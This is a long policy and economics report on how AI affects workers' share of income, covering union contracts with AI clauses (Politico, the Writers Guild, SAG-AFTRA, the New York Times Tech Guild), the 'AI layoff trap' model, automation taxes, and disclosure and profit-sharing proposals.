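Most of the long decline in the labour share happened before AI could have caused it. The share fell from 58.4 per cent in 1970 to 51.7 per cent by 2022, and it barely moved in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

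The labour share's drop of 2.3 percentage points since 2024 is harder to dismiss, since it coincides with the spread of agents. But AI has displaced too few jobs to explain it. Suppose AI has displaced 700,000 US jobs, the top of the rough range that the payroll evidence suggests, that each cost an employer $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, and that none of the displaced workers found other work. The lost pay and benefits would total $70 billion a year, about 0.2 per cent of a gross domestic income of more than $30 trillion. The fall in the labour share is roughly ten times as large.

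AI could have lowered the labour share in other ways. The threat of automation may be holding down pay, as in Leduc and Liu's model. Building data centres could matter more for now, because it adds to output immediately and much of the money becomes profit at chip makers, which employ few people relative to their sales. AI would then be reducing the labour share mainly through what companies spend on it, even if those companies have gained little from using it.

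Tariffs, a normal swing in profits late in an expansion, or later revisions to the data could also explain part of the drop. S&P Global (2026) cites the economist James Knightley, who says workers have been receiving less of the rewards from growth for 25 years. The New York Fed calculation stops in 2024, just before the latest fall, and extending it to 2026 would help show how much AI contributed. If the fall is concentrated in the industries that sell chips and computing, the investment boom is more likely the cause. If pay has fallen fastest relative to output in software, finance and professional services, AI is probably already reducing workers' share in those industries.

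## What have professional workers' unions won on AI?

Professional workers' unions have mostly won a say in how employers introduce AI, such as advance notice and the right to negotiate over its effects. Few of their contracts protect jobs, and almost none give staff a share of the employer's gains from AI. Contracts that mention AI are recent and spreading quickly. The NewsGuild, the main union for US journalists, had more than two dozen in 2025, according to MediaPost's *Fair AI*. By July 2026 it had between 85 and 90, its president said in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Clauses on technology in general are much older. Kresge's *Negotiating Tech* (2025) collected such clauses from over 175 of the more than 500 US contracts it reviewed.

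### Notice and the duty to bargain

Unionised US employers already have to bargain over using AI to do union members' work, as NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* points out. But a union may not learn about a system until it is running, which a notice clause is meant to prevent. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, must give 60 days' notice of any generative AI system that will meaningfully affect working conditions, and the union can negotiate over the effects, according to Briefly's *Amid internal uncertainty, the VTDigger's new union contract guarantees journalists' input*.

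ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, accepted a similar duty in late 2023, when its union represented 376 people. CODE-CWA's *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA Collective Bargaining Yields First-of-its-Kind Tentative Agreement* sets out the terms. ZeniMax must tell the union when AI may affect members' work and bargain over the effects if the union asks. It also agreed to six principles, which require AI to be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable. This was probably a small concession, because Microsoft had already adopted the same principles for its own AI products.

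Axios describes the ZeniMax terms as requiring AI to support workers and not replace them. The union's announcement describes a weaker commitment, to AI that augments people's abilities without harming them, and does not mention a ban on replacement. The clause also covers only AI, and while talks on the rest of the contract dragged on, Microsoft outsourced testing work without telling the union, according to CWA's *Microsoft’s Bargaining Delays Leave Video Game Workers Without Union Contracts*. Members ratified a contract with pay rises and some job security measures after more than two years of bargaining.

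The weakest version of this right is a committee. The contract for the New York Times' software staff set one up to discuss the possible effects of generative AI, and the committee has to meet twice a year if the union asks.

Notice clauses suit a technology that changes quickly because they don't have to name particular tools. But an employer that has given notice and bargained in good faith can usually go ahead without the union's agreement. The clause gives the union time to organise opposition, which is much more useful if the union can strike or embarrass the employer.

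### The Politico arbitration

The best test of a notice clause so far came at Politico, a Washington news organisation. Its first union contract, ratified in 2024, requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially change people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

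Politico's management introduced two AI tools without following the AI rules in its union contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage. The other wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers and cited journalists' work in them. No human edited either tool's output, and both made factual errors. The union began filing grievances in August 2024, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract.

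The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. NewsGuild's *VICTORY* (2026) reports that Politico agreed to shut down the report-writing tool and never revive the live summaries. The details come from the union's press releases, but Axios also reports that management dismantled the tools.

The Politico ruling was a clear win that went beyond what the contract strictly required, since the contract did not ban either tool. But it came 15 months after the first grievance, long after the election. It also rested partly on the arbitrator's finding that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match human accuracy. A more accurate system might pass that test. Politico would still have to give notice and bargain, but it could do so and then launch the system.

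### Consent and pay in Hollywood

Film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract the Writers Guild of America won, studios cannot make writers use AI and must disclose when material they give writers came from an AI system. Text written by AI also does not count as source material. A writer who adapts existing material can receive less pay and a smaller credit than one who starts from nothing, so without this rule a studio could have generated a poor first draft and hired a writer to "adapt" it.

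The 2026 renewal kept these terms and added one on training. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system now has to notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. The studio does not have to agree to any payment. The contract also requires more streaming series to employ two writers during filming, besides the one who runs the show. That rule does not mention AI, but it may protect more jobs than the clauses that do, because it requires a specific number of writers.

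Studios can now make a digital replica of an actor's face or voice. The 2023 contract won by SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, requires a producer to describe the intended use and get the actor's consent for each project. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, if a replica appears in the film it was made for, the producer estimates how many days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person and generally pays for those days. If the scenes would have taken four days and the actor earns $1,500 a day, the producer owes $6,000, plus any residuals, which are payments for later showings. The studio may still save on sets, travel and crew, but not on the actor's wage.

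SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract goes further. An advertiser that uses a replica for a performance the actor would otherwise have given in person must pay at least 1.5 times the normal session fee, plus the usual fees for showing the advertisement, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025).

Pay rules are hard to enforce if performers don't know how a company has used their replicas. The video game contract therefore requires employers to report, within 90 days of a game's release, how they calculated the pay and which characters used replicas, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

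SAG-AFTRA closed several gaps when it renewed the film and television contract in 2026. The table draws on the union's guide to the 2023 terms and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from film footage, without a scan | Not stated explicitly | Same protection as a scanned replica |
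| Replica the producer did not create | Consent needed, pay left to the actor to negotiate | At least the minimum day rate, plus residuals |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | No specific rule | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
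| Wholly synthetic performer | Notice and bargaining | Producer must also show "significant additional value" |
| Licence to train a public AI system | No specific rule | Notice, and talks if the union asks |

The strike rule directly protects the union's leverage, because a studio that could finish a series with replicas would lose much less during a walkout. Similarly, a software firm loses less when AI can do its engineers' work on its own.

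Synthetic performers are a harder case because they are not copies of any identifiable actor, so the studio needs nobody's consent. Before the talks, the union was expected to demand that producers pay into a fund whatever a human actor would have earned in the role. The idea became known as the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, and resembles the royalty that record companies agreed to pay the musicians' union in the 1940s. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused, saying their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

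A producer who wants a synthetic performer in a human role has to notify the actors' union, bargain, and show that the performer adds significant value compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. If they disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more in damages than an actor would have earned. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so the first few arbitrations will largely decide how much the rule protects actors. The union expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers. That may be right while synthetic performers save little money, but a studio that could replace most of a cast would have good reason to wait.

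### Limits on replacement, and severance

A few contracts directly limit job losses from AI. The contract at the New Republic, a political magazine, bars AI from causing layoffs, reducing union members' pay or filling vacant posts. Journalists may use it to help with their work, but not as the main tool for creating it.

The rule on vacancies is unusual because it concerns people the magazine has not hired yet, and most displacement so far seems to have happened through reduced hiring. But the contract still lets the magazine leave a post empty and ask the remaining staff to produce more with AI's help. The 2023 actors' contract protects newcomers better in one respect, because studios cannot use digital replicas in place of background actors until they have hired the number of people the contract covers.

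In 2024, the digital publisher Ziff Davis accepted a ban on layoffs and pay cuts caused by generative AI. Nieman Lab reports that this was the first such ban in a NewsGuild contract, and that talks turned in the union's favour after members authorised a walkout on Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. The threat was well timed because sites that review products can earn a lot from shopping links that day.

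Other contracts accept that AI will replace some people and require the company to compensate them. CBS News staff who lose their jobs to AI receive 50 per cent more severance pay than they otherwise would, according to TheWrap's *CBS News to Give Employees Larger Severance if They’re Replaced by AI*. Someone due 20 weeks' pay would get 30. The extra pay helps the worker, but the company recovers it within ten weeks of no longer paying the salary, so the clause is unlikely to stop many replacements. It also gives the company a reason to blame a layoff on something else.

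Limits on AI do not protect staff from job losses with other causes, which have been severe in journalism. The Los Angeles Times union shrank from roughly 450 members in 2022 to just over 200 by mid-2025 through layoffs, buyouts and departures, according to NewsGuild's *Los Angeles Times journalists approve new contract by 87% after three years*. The Politico union said it represented over 270 journalists when it won its arbitration and over 225 when it announced the remedy, but it did not explain the drop in its announcements.

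### Demands for a share of the money

In 2026, journalists at The New York Times asked for a share of licensing revenue and rules on human oversight and bylines. Management rejected or rewrote most of their AI proposals in April, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). The union was still rallying outside the building for AI protections on 20 May.

The same article describes a one-day strike at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, partly over AI. Its chief product officer said it was too soon to know where the tools would end up, and so too soon to make guarantees in a multi-year contract. This is a fair objection to detailed rules about particular tools, but it is less persuasive against a notice clause or a percentage of licensing income, since neither requires predicting what the technology will do.

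### Petitions and minority unions in technology

Staff at large technology companies have organised for years, but mostly in ways that do not lead to union contracts. In 2018 around 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the project's contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in 2025. About 20,000 people joined the walkout of 1 November 2018 over sexual misconduct. It helped end compulsory arbitration for Google's employees, but Google refused the organisers' demand for a workers' representative on its board. A company can choose which of a petition's demands to meet and later reverse its decision. Unlike Politico's journalists, who could turn to an arbitrator when management ignored its promises, the Google employees who signed the letter had no such recourse.

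The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in January 2021, is more permanent than a petition. Members pay dues, elect leaders and support one another in disputes. But US employers only have to bargain with a union if most workers in a defined group support it, and the Alphabet union began with a few hundred members in a company of more than 130,000. It therefore cannot negotiate pay or AI rules for most of Google's staff.

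The Alphabet Workers Union has won votes in a few small groups, mainly people who work for Google through contractors. In 2023 a team of YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted unanimously to join. Google refused to bargain, saying the staffing company Cognizant was their employer, and the team lost their jobs in early 2024 when their contract ended.

After Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, the Alphabet Workers Union's board called on tech workers everywhere to organise, according to Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers* (2026). Axios quotes a software engineer and union member who sees a "large groundswell" of organising among people who have realised that good engineers can lose their jobs overnight. Organisers have an interest in reporting a surge. Union coverage in computer jobs was only 4.4 per cent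 in 2025, though that figure would not capture a surge that began in 2026.

### The New York Times strike

Even a tech union with full bargaining rights can find it hard to put pressure on an employer. The Times Tech Guild represents software developers, designers and project managers at The New York Times. It won its election in March 2022 but still had no contract when its members went on strike on 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election.

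The New York Times site stayed up during the Tech Guild's strike, and its popular election forecast ran as planned. The Objective's *New York Times Tech Guild strike exposes frictions in solidarity* (2024) reports that roughly 400 people worked on the newspaper's technology during the election, including many contractors and an estimated 100 of the guild's nearly 700 members, who crossed the picket line. The union listed smaller faults, such as slow apps, broken links in emails and ads that did not appear in some browsers, according to MediaPost's *'The New York Times' Tech Workers End Strike Without A Contract*.

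A software strike does damage slowly. A newspaper whose typesetters went on strike in 1962 could not print the next day's edition, but a website keeps running on code that people wrote months earlier. The damage comes from repairs and improvements that nobody makes, and it builds up while the strikers lose pay every day. AI that can maintain code would probably slow the damage further.

After eight days, the strikers returned to work without a contract. Management told staff that the strike had cost each of them 2.3 per cent of annual pay, more than $3,500 on average, and had changed nothing. A month later the two sides reached a three-year deal. NewsGuild (2024) lists guaranteed raises of up to 8.25 per cent, with the largest for the lowest paid, extra pay for on-call work, better protection for people on visas, and a rule that the company needs "just cause" to dismiss anyone.

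Whether the strike paid off depends on how much of this it caused. The figures imply average pay of about $152,000. Someone on that salary who received 8.25 per cent in equal annual steps would earn about $25,000 extra over the three years, so the strike would be worth its cost if it caused about a seventh of the raise. The true gain was probably smaller, because higher earners got smaller raises. The timing suggests the strike helped, since talks had moved slowly for two years and sped up after members voted to authorise it. A shop steward also said that after earlier walkouts by other Times staff, management insisted it would not move, then made a better offer some weeks later.

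### Does the usual union campaign fit tech?

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who both worked on the failed campaign to organise Twitter, argue in *Against Tech Oligarchy* (2026) that the standard union campaign suits technology companies badly. Such a campaign stays quiet until a majority has signed up and saves open conflict for the contract talks. This works in a factory, where everyone knows that a walkout stops production. Tech workers often do not know which of them could cause real disruption, and the book gives the Times strike as its example of workers finding out too late. Tan and Redwine want workers to confront managers over specific grievances long before anyone mentions a union, so that they learn where they have power (summarised in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting*, 2026).

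In May 2026, about 2,100 IT staff at the University of California voted to join an existing union, University Professional and Technical Employees, in the largest effort to organise US technology workers so far. The new members gain the right to bargain over the introduction of AI tools, according to *University of California IT employees form biggest tech worker union*. Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026) says the campaign used familiar methods. The campaign's best argument was the contract that colleagues already had, which included protection against layoffs. One organiser, Max Belasco, had accepted a promotion into a non-union job, but within a year his former colleagues had caught up with him on pay and were paying less for health insurance.

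The University of California is easier to organise than most software companies. It is a public employer with an established union, so staff could see what a contract would give them, whereas few engineers at Google or Meta have colleagues in similar jobs with a union contract. The vote there is therefore good evidence that the usual organising methods can work on tech workers, but weaker evidence that they would work against a private company that resists.

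Tan and Redwine's approach is risky because open confrontation identifies activists early, and they say that technology companies have used layoffs since 2022 partly to get rid of activists. But the Twitter campaign stayed quiet and still failed. Nobody has yet tested the two approaches on similar companies, and both depend on workers' willingness to take risks while jobs are scarce. Redwine thinks that organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and has since revived mostly because of AI.

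### Europe and South Korea

Broader union coverage has not by itself produced many agreements on AI. Many European countries have much higher coverage than the United States, yet in a survey reported by Eurofound, the European Union's research agency for working conditions, only 20 per cent of service-sector unions had an agreement on AI. This may be partly because some European staff can raise the issue through works councils, which the law provides for in several countries, so their unions have less need to bargain over it.

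South Korean chip workers have come closer than any of these groups to a fixed share of the gains from AI. In September 2025 SK hynix, which makes memory chips for AI data centres, agreed with its unions to set aside 10 per cent of annual operating profit for staff bonuses. It also removed the old bonus cap of ten times monthly base pay. The bonus pool therefore grows automatically when the AI boom raises profits. Unions at its rival Samsung Electronics pressed for a similar formula in 2026.

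AI increased demand for these workers' products but could not do most of their work, so a strike would have cost their employer more than before. Programmers and journalists lack this advantage. The deal gives the workers a share of the profits from selling to the AI industry, so it does not show that workers can win a share of the savings when AI replaces them.

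## What else could give professional workers a share?

Few professional workers have a union contract, and a contract binds only the employers that sign it. Governments could instead tax automation, improve workers' alternatives to their current jobs, give staff a say over how employers use AI, or make workers part-owners. The strongest argument for looking beyond bargaining comes from a model in which competition pushes firms to automate so much that their owners lose too.

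### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, but most of the lost sales fall on other firms. The result depends on three quantities:

- s, the saving on each automated task, which is the wage minus the cost of AI
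- ℓ, the spending that the industry loses for each automated task
- k, which measures how quickly the cost of integrating AI rises as a firm automates more of its work.

With N identical firms sharing sales equally, each keeps the whole of s but bears only ℓ ÷ N of the lost spending. It automates until the next task would cost more to integrate than it saves:

share of tasks automated by firms acting separately = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

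share that would maximise their joint profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

In the paper's example, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, so s, the saving per automated task, is 0.7 of the wage. Workers spend half their income in the industry, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of the income that displaced workers lose. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35 of the wage. With very many firms, each firm's share of that loss, ℓ ÷ N, is close to zero, and firms automate twice as much as they would if they acted together.

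If k equals the wage, firms automate 70 per cent of tasks instead of 35 per cent. At 35 per cent, their profits would rise by about 6 per cent of the original wage bill and workers' income would fall by about 25 per cent. At 70 per cent, lost sales and integration costs cancel the entire saving, so owners gain nothing, and workers' income falls by 49 per cent.

A firm that held back from automating would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and would give up its own savings. Automating is therefore the best choice for each firm whatever the others do, even if they all foresee the result. More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 35 per cent of tasks, two firms about 53 per cent and seven firms 65 per cent.

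### Why bargaining in one firm falls short

If a union wins severance pay for each displaced worker, the gap narrows because automation saves the firm less and the people it lays off have more to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the gap closes only if severance replaces all the lost income. The remaining loss falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in the talks. Agreements among firms to limit automation would be hard to keep, because each firm could gain by cheating and none can easily see how much the others automate. If half of a large number of firms kept to an agreement, half of the gap would remain.

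They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that the firm imposes on others, ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N). In the example, this is about 35 per cent of the wage, or $35,000 a year for a $100,000 job. The tax halves the saving from automation, so firms choose the joint optimum of 35 per cent.

The paper's claim that only a tax can do this seems too strong. Severance of 35 per cent of the wage would cut a firm's saving by as much as the tax, and with very many firms it would lead to the same 35 per cent. The paper reaches a different conclusion because it counts severance as a cost when it recalculates the joint optimum, but judges the tax against the original one. Bargaining in one firm is weak because it leaves rivals free to automate. A severance rule for the whole industry, set by law or by a contract that covered every firm, would avoid this problem.

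### Does the trap describe the real economy?

No real industry depends so heavily on its own workers' spending. If software engineers spent 2 per cent of their income on software, their employers would do best jointly by automating 68.6 per cent of tasks, almost the same as the 70 per cent they would choose separately. The model makes more sense for the economy as a whole, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem because laid-off workers also spend less elsewhere. But when spending falls across the economy, the central bank can cut interest rates and the government can spend more, and the model includes neither response.

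The paper also counts lower prices as a loss. In the basic version, firms sell the same output for less, so part of their lost revenue is a saving for customers. The paper acknowledges that its measure of welfare understates consumers' gains in a variant where AI produces more than people do.

The assumption that owners spend nothing in the industry matters less. If owners spent half of their profits there, seven firms would automate 61 per cent of tasks, down from 65 but still far above 35.

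How quickly displaced workers recover their income matters most. The table uses the other figures from the example, with very many firms and k equal to the wage.

| Lost income that displaced workers recover | Share firms automate | Joint optimum | Tax that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 35% of the wage |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | 20% of the wage |
| 90% | 70% | 65% | 5% of the wage |
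| 100% | 70% | 70% | None |
| 110% | 70% | 75% | Subsidy of 5% of the wage |

The last row describes displaced workers who move to better jobs, in which case firms automate too little. *The End of Work?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, predicts that cheaper tools will raise demand and create new kinds of work. It notes that more people make film effects today than before computer graphics. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses. Both can be right, since an occupation can grow while the workers who lost their jobs in it never recover.

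The clearest sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs. US profits rose strongly in 2026, so the economy does not seem to be in the trap yet. The paper describes a weakness in the economy that could matter later, not a crisis already under way.

### Taxing automation

Setting the tax too high could do more damage than having none. If a government assumed that displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income when they really recover 90 per cent, its tax would hold automation at 35 per cent when the best level was 65 per cent. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the gap, so the loss from this 30-point error is 36 times the loss from the 5-point error that firms would make untaxed. A small tax that the government could raise later would be safer, especially as estimates of displacement by AI still vary widely.

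The tax office would also have to decide what counts as an automated task. That is fairly easy when a company closes a call centre, but much harder when an engineer does more work with an AI assistant and the company hires fewer juniors. Firms could move the work abroad, which is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or charges at the border, as with carbon taxes.

An automation tax gives workers a share only if the government spends the money on them. Refunding it to firms would restore their profits and give displaced workers none of the money. Spending it on retraining or income support would help those workers. It would also replace more of their lost income, which would reduce the tax needed later. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), the Democratic congressman Greg Casar proposes using a tax on AI to pay for a mass employment programme.

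### Better alternatives for workers

Full employment, meaning that nearly everyone who wants a job can find one, gives workers without a union more bargaining power because other employers compete for them. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues in *On AI* (2026) that full employment should be the main goal of AI policy. He would use revenue from AI's gains to create jobs in areas such as care and education.

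In the earlier wage example, the programmer has a bargaining share of one tenth. If a tight job market raised the programmer's outside offer from $80,000 to $120,000, the wage would rise from $92,000 to $128,000. If a union instead raised the bargaining share to one half and the outside offer stayed at $80,000, the wage would rise to $140,000. The best evidence that a tight job market raises pay is the wage growth of typical workers in the late 1990s.

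Low overall unemployment does not guarantee demand for a particular skill, however. The US unemployment rate was only 4.1 per cent when Sperling wrote in November 2026, yet young software developers were struggling to find work. New care jobs would help them avoid unemployment but would do little for their bargaining power unless those jobs paid nearly as much as programming.

The same is true of a job guarantee. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) describes a resolution by Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic congresswoman, for locally run public jobs paying at least $25 an hour, or about $52,000 a year full-time. That would help a graduate with no offers but not a programmer who can earn $80,000 elsewhere. Public jobs also cost more than cheques. Sperling recounts that Franklin Roosevelt heard this from his advisers in the 1930s but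 chose jobs anyway, to preserve people's self-respect. Men who joined one of his programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives.

Income support protects people but does not necessarily raise their pay. The Austrian reforms described earlier raised unemployment benefits, and wages rose by less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefits. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has no effect on automation in the layoff trap model, because it adds the same amount to demand no matter how many people firms replace. Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, objects in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the model assumes this result. If the payment let people retrain or wait for a better job, they would recover more of their lost income and the gap would shrink. The criticism is fair, and the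 paper says its finding does not cover every design. But the Austrian evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect on pay.

Targeted insurance would do more for people whose jobs disappear. Unemployment insurance in the United States replaces only part of a wage for a limited time, as Equitable Growth notes, and usually excludes people looking for their first job, who seem to have borne most of the displacement so far. Wage insurance would pay part of the difference when someone takes a new job at lower pay. Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme subsidises workers whose employers cut their hours, and AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits it with helping the country avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. That is good evidence that such subsidies help in a temporary slump, but they may only delay job losses when AI has permanently replaced the work.

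Edwards (2026) calls health insurance the main obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed in the United States, because people who lose a job often have to pay their former employer's share of the premium as well as their own. Separating health insurance from employment would therefore also give people who keep their jobs more bargaining power, since they could more easily afford to quit.

The main American precedent for helping displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and income support to people who lost jobs to imports. Economic Security Project, a campaign group, draws on research into its failure and argues that new help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave workers free to choose. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues instead that existing kinds of social programme can cope with any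 amount of unemployment from AI, and that productive technology makes them easier to afford. But he is addressing how people without work can live decently, and someone who loses a $180,000 salary could live decently and still get very little of the gain from AI.

### A say over decisions

German works councils give staff some control without a strike. The employer must tell the council about plans to introduce AI, and since 2021 the council has been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. In businesses with more than 20 employees, major changes such as mass layoffs usually also require a "social plan", which compensates the people who lose out. If the employer and the council cannot agree on a plan, a conciliation board can impose one. The council can make the employer pay for some of the harm, much as severance does in the layoff trap, but it cannot veto the change.

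The usual objection to councils is that they slow the adoption of new technology. The German robot study described earlier found no sign of this, but robots take months to plan and install. A software company may change its AI tools several times a year, and consulting on each change would be a much greater burden. Limiting consultation to changes that could cut jobs or pay would avoid most of the delay.

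*Strike while AI is hot*, a paper by the British think tank IPPR, proposes requiring UK employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and giving workers seats on company boards. A levy would also pay for training, legal help or union membership that workers could take from job to job, which would suit people who change employers often. US law bars employers from setting up or funding bodies that negotiate with them on behalf of staff. This rule aims to prevent sham unions, but it also makes works councils hard to introduce.

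Sector-wide bargaining sets pay and conditions for a whole industry, so no employer can undercut the others. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) recommends it because AI is advancing fastest in fields with few union members, such as legal services, finance and office administration. Organising those fields one workplace at a time could take decades.

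The clearest recent American example is a 2023 California law that set a $20 minimum wage at large fast-food chains and created a council of employers, workers and others that can raise it. Economists still disagree about whether the higher wage reduced employment. A similar council for software or accounting could set minimum severance for people replaced by AI and leave salaries to individual negotiation, which would avoid the strongest engineers' main objection to unions.

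Rules for a whole industry are harder on small firms, which may be unable to afford terms that suit large ones. Severance set high enough to prevent wasteful automation would, like a tax, also prevent some useful automation if officials overestimated the harm. A council that represents current staff would have little reason to look after people trying to enter the profession.

### Advance notice

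The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The engineer on $180,000 in the earlier example would lose $30,000 during a two-month search without pay, and 60 days' notice would cover almost all of that. But notice gives workers no power to change the decision, and federal law does not require employers to say whether AI was the reason.

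Several states have tried to add that explanation. New York began asking employers in 2025 whether AI contributed to a layoff, but *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice had cited AI in the year since. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts. Companies may be more willing to cite AI in an announcement, where it can impress investors, than on a government form. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the question will remain a mere checkbox until employers have clear guidance on what counts.

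California's SB 951, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, a relocation or a closure. The state will publish quarterly summaries. The law does not change the number of layoffs that triggers a notice, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) by Littler, a law firm that represents employers. Connecticut introduced a similar disclosure rule in October. In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

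New York's AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 staff to report each year how many people AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut, what jobs it had created and which vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The reports would still leave out jobs that a growing company never created because of AI. As of August 2026, the legislature had passed the bill but the governor had not signed it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

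Reporting rules are the cheapest of these measures and should hardly slow AI adoption. The main risk is bad data, because employers often cannot say whether AI, weak sales or earlier over-hiring caused a particular cut, and a legal duty to report cuts caused by AI gives them a reason to choose another explanation.

### Owning part of the company

Profit-sharing and employee shares could give staff part of the gain even when AI makes them easier to replace, but they would do little about the layoff trap. In the example with seven firms, giving workers half of all profits would reduce automation only from 65 to about 64 per cent of tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that no firm would share profits voluntarily, since each would recover only a few cents of every shared dollar through higher sales. Technology companies do grant shares to attract and keep scarce staff, a motive the model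 leaves out. People who become easy to replace can therefore expect smaller grants.

France makes profit-sharing compulsory at firms with at least 50 employees. The standard formula for the amount that staff receive is:

profit share = ½ × (profit after tax − 5% of the owners' equity) × (wages ÷ value added)

Suppose a firm makes €10 million after tax, has equity of €40 million and pays 60 per cent of its value added in wages. Staff receive ½ × €8 million × 0.6, or €2.4 million. If AI then raises profit to €14 million and cuts the wage share to 40 per cent, they receive ½ × €12 million × 0.4, which is still €2.4 million. Staff get none of the extra €4 million because the formula shrinks their share as machines replace labour. A fixed percentage of profit, like the bonus pool that chip workers won at SK hynix, would avoid this.

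Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar (2023), in *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms*, studied France's 1990 extension of mandatory profit-sharing to smaller firms. Workers' share of the firms' income rose by 1.8 percentage points, with no effect on investment or productivity. But before the reform, an unusual number of firms had stayed just below the old threshold of 100 employees, which suggests that some limited their growth to avoid sharing profits. The gains went to lower-skilled staff, while the total pay of higher-skilled staff did not change, so employers might offset engineers' profit share with smaller raises. Owning shares in an employer is also risky, because a company in trouble may cut jobs just as its share price falls.

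Wider ownership could include people who have no employer. In Forward Future, Santens proposes that public companies issue new shares worth about 1.5 per cent of their stock each year to a national fund, which would pay everyone a dividend. At its first-day valuation of about $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would contribute $26 billion in shares a year, or about $77 for each American. A fund that held shares in many companies could pay much more over time, but it would pay a displaced programmer no more than anyone else. Sperling also worries that universal payments would use up money that could create jobs.

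### Payment for data

Professionals could also ask AI companies to pay for using their work as training data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that journalists, researchers and artists cannot do this alone, because information costs almost nothing to copy and competition pushes its price towards zero. They want trusted organisations to negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting for large groups of contributors.

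Like an interchangeable engineer, a single writer can demand almost nothing, because an AI company that loses one writer's articles can train on millions of others. If most writers withheld their work together, the company would lose much more. Their leverage would still depend on how well the company could do without their work, for example by using older material or training on the output of a rival's system.

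A 2025 settlement gives some idea of what acting together can achieve. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Few authors would have sued individually for $3,000. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement paid for the piracy and did not create a right to payment for training.

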